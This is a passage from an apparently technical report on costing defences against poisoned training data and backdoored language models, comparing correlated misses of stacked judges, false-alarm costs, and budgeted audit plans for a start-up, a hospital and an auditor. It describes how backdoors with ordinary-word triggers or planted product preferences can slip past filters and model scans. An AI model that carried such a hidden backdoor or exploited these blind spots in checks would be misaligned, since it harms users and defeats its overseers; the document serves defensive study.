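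Nobody appears to have measured c for a data filter combined with a model audit. The closest evidence comes from checks on the actions of AI agents. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, the two together would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. A list of fixed rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks, so the result for rules plus a judge may be too optimistic for a deliberate attack.

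*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A defender who already uses one language model as a judge will therefore probably gain more from adding a word count, a gradient check or a comparison with the base model than from adding a second judge.

### The price of false alarms

Adding a check can lower the miss rate, but it also produces more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of clean items, the share that at least one of them flags is

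1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

In the earlier case of 52,000 training examples, paying someone $50 an hour to read the 2,800 flagged examples costs about $1,170, while a Luna judge costs $3. Deleting flagged examples unread avoids that expense but throws away good data. Because the filters in *Insider Training* delete whatever they flag, Draganov and colleagues prioritize a low false-positive rate over a high true-positive rate.

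Paying for a stronger judge makes sense only if it saves reviewers enough reading or catches more poisoned examples. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so judging the same dataset with it would cost about $286. The same money would pay a reviewer to read almost 700 flagged examples.

A false alarm about a whole model can do damage if it triggers an automatic repair. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied backdoor repairs to image models that had almost no poison in their training data and no working backdoor. One repair method's detector found nothing in such a model, and forcing the repair to run anyway lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The model's owner should therefore confirm an alarm with a different test before changing the weights.

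A further check is worth buying if

chance of an attack × extra share caught × harm > cost of the check + false-alarm rate × cost of investigating

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being poisoned, an undetected attack would cost $50,000, and the first check misses 30% of attacks. An independent second check that also misses 30% would catch another 21% of attacks, which is worth $105 per model. If the two checks shared the weakness in the example above, the second would catch only about another 9% of attacks, worth about $44 per model.

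If the second check costs $2 to run and a false alarm takes four hours to investigate, the expected total cost is $22 at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The check is then worth buying whether or not it fails independently of the first. In the Phantom Transfer tests, direct questions flagged a clean model 30% of the time. At that rate the total rises to $62, and the check is worth buying only if it fails independently of the first.

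### No comparison at equal cost

No published experiment seems to have compared how many attacks data checks and model checks each stop on the same budget. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences rarely report running time, and they recommend measuring it on identical hardware.

Studies that do report the time or computation a defense needs often let another resource differ between the methods they compare. *GARD* (2026) timed four repairs for image-text models on the same type of graphics card. The repairs took between 42 and 215 minutes, but the fastest used 20,000 clean images and the two slowest used 500,000 clean image-text pairs. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the computation that several data filters need per example, but does not give them equal budgets.

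The amount of clean data affects how much accuracy a model loses in a repair, as well as how long the repair takes. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a method that prunes and then fine-tunes a model lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it. A small team with little trusted data could therefore lose much more accuracy than the published figure for the same repair.

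The three budgets below rest on the costs and error rates of individual methods, because no experiment has tested these combinations.

### A start-up with $500 a month

A start-up fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter open model every month on 20,000 examples, of which 2,000 are new. It has already screened the older examples. Staff time costs $50 an hour.

The choice of provider comes first, because it determines which model checks are possible. According to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), the cloud service Together AI lets customers download the LoRA adapter, so the start-up can run tests that need the weights. Together AI's *Pricing* says the company charges for the tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, plus any validation tokens. With 300 tokens per example and three passes, the job processes 18 million tokens. CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning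 Plans & Pricing* lists a rate of $0.48 per million tokens in May 2026, so the job costs about $9.

| Step, in order | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record who supplied each new example and save the previous adapter | 0.5 | $25 |
| Read 300 random new examples | 2.5 | $125 |
| Run a word-frequency filter and a Luna judge on the new examples, then read the flags | 1.6 | $81 |
| Fine-tune | 0 | $9 |
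| Scan the new model and compare it with its base on a list of tasks | 1 | $57 |
| Keep a reserve for investigating alarms | 4 | $200 |

The estimate for reading flagged examples assumes that each filter wrongly flags 5% of clean examples. The model checks include two hours on a rented H100 at $3.49 an hour, the starting price that Wyse's *together ai* listed in April 2026.

Monthly reading also works against a patient attacker. If someone plants only five examples a month, the reviewer will have seen about nine of the 60 by the end of the year. The start-up can also ask the new model and the previous one the same direct questions for a few cents. A favourite politician that appears only in the new model's answers deserves investigation, and comparing the two models should cause fewer false alarms than judging one alone.

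The main remaining risk is poison that neither the reviewer nor the filters catch and that affects the model only under an untested condition. A backdoor in the base model could also survive all these steps, because the task comparison uses the base model as its standard for normal behavior.

### A hospital with $4,000

A hospital has 10,000 pairs of clinical notes and summaries, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on its own server. Clinicians cost $100 an hour and technicians $50. The hospital has access to both the data and the weights, and can keep patient records on its own machines throughout.

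1. A technician downloads the base model from its developer, checks the hashes and runs a backdoor scan. This costs about $52.
2. Clinicians read 300 random pairs, at two minutes each, for $1,000. If 1% of the pairs are poisoned and the clinicians would recognise them, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The pairs they approve also give the hospital a small trusted set.
3. A technician spends eight hours setting up and running two filters on the server, for $400. One is a language-model judge, and the other is GradSentry, which examines gradients instead of wording. A clinician then reads 60 of the flagged pairs for $200.
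4. The hospital deletes the remaining flagged pairs and fine-tunes the model. Three passes take one to four GPU-hours and cost at most $8.
5. Clinicians compare 150 of the model's summaries with the original notes, for $500. If they find no planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of similar summaries contain one that a clinician would recognise.

These steps cost about $2,160. Reading every flagged pair would cost more than the rest of the budget. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of clean pairs, a clinician would need over 32 hours to read the roughly 975 false alarms, at a cost of $3,250. Deleting the flagged pairs is cheaper, but a technician should first check that they do not come mostly from patients with one rare disease.

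The remaining $1,840 is reserved for an incident. If the model behaves abnormally, the hospital can train several versions, each without one department's data. Six such runs would cost at most $48, and most of the reserve would pay clinicians to compare the results.

This plan could miss a slight preference for one company's drug, because the same clinicians might find it reasonable in both the training data and the summaries. A technician could spend about an hour counting how often each drug appears in the summaries but not in the notes, which does not depend on a clinician's opinion. The plan could also miss a backdoor triggered by ordinary words such as "fever", because the 150 summaries may not include the exact combination that sets it off.

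### An auditor with one week

Suppose an auditor has the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model but none of its training data. The auditor has 40 working hours and $200 for computing, which buys about 57 hours on an H100 at $3.49 an hour. On the first morning, the auditor should ask the owner for the base model, a list of the model's main uses, the names of the data suppliers and a sample of the data. Even 300 random examples would be useful, because reading them and scanning the weights would probably miss somewhat different attacks.

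| Day | Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Scan for malware, run Microsoft's backdoor scanner and read the strings it extracts | 1 |
| Tuesday | Compare the model with its base on 141 tasks and on its main uses | 3 |
| Wednesday | Train a clean model to match its activations, then read the prompts where the two differ most | 2 |
| Thursday | Rank possible trigger words for the most worrying behaviour, after running the test overnight | 15 |
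| Friday | Repeat the tests that raised alarms and write the report | Up to 36 |

Friday's reserve is large because false alarms are likely. If each of the four backdoor tests wrongly flags 5% of clean models and their errors are independent, 19% of clean models will trigger at least one alarm. The auditor could instead spend the 36 hours on the six clean fine-tunes that Khilar's weight comparison needs, but Khilar tested it only on models with about half a billion parameters or fewer.

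If the auditor uses the base model for comparison in both Tuesday's and Wednesday's tests, and the base model contains the same backdoor, neither test will show a difference. Using a related model from another developer on Wednesday reduces this risk. Monday's scan does not need a clean model for comparison, but it can miss a trigger that the audited model has not memorised.

The auditor is most likely to miss a behaviour that appears only for a particular kind of user or subject. The owner may know which people, companies or products an attacker would want to favour, so an hour spent listing them with the owner could be more useful than another day of scanning.
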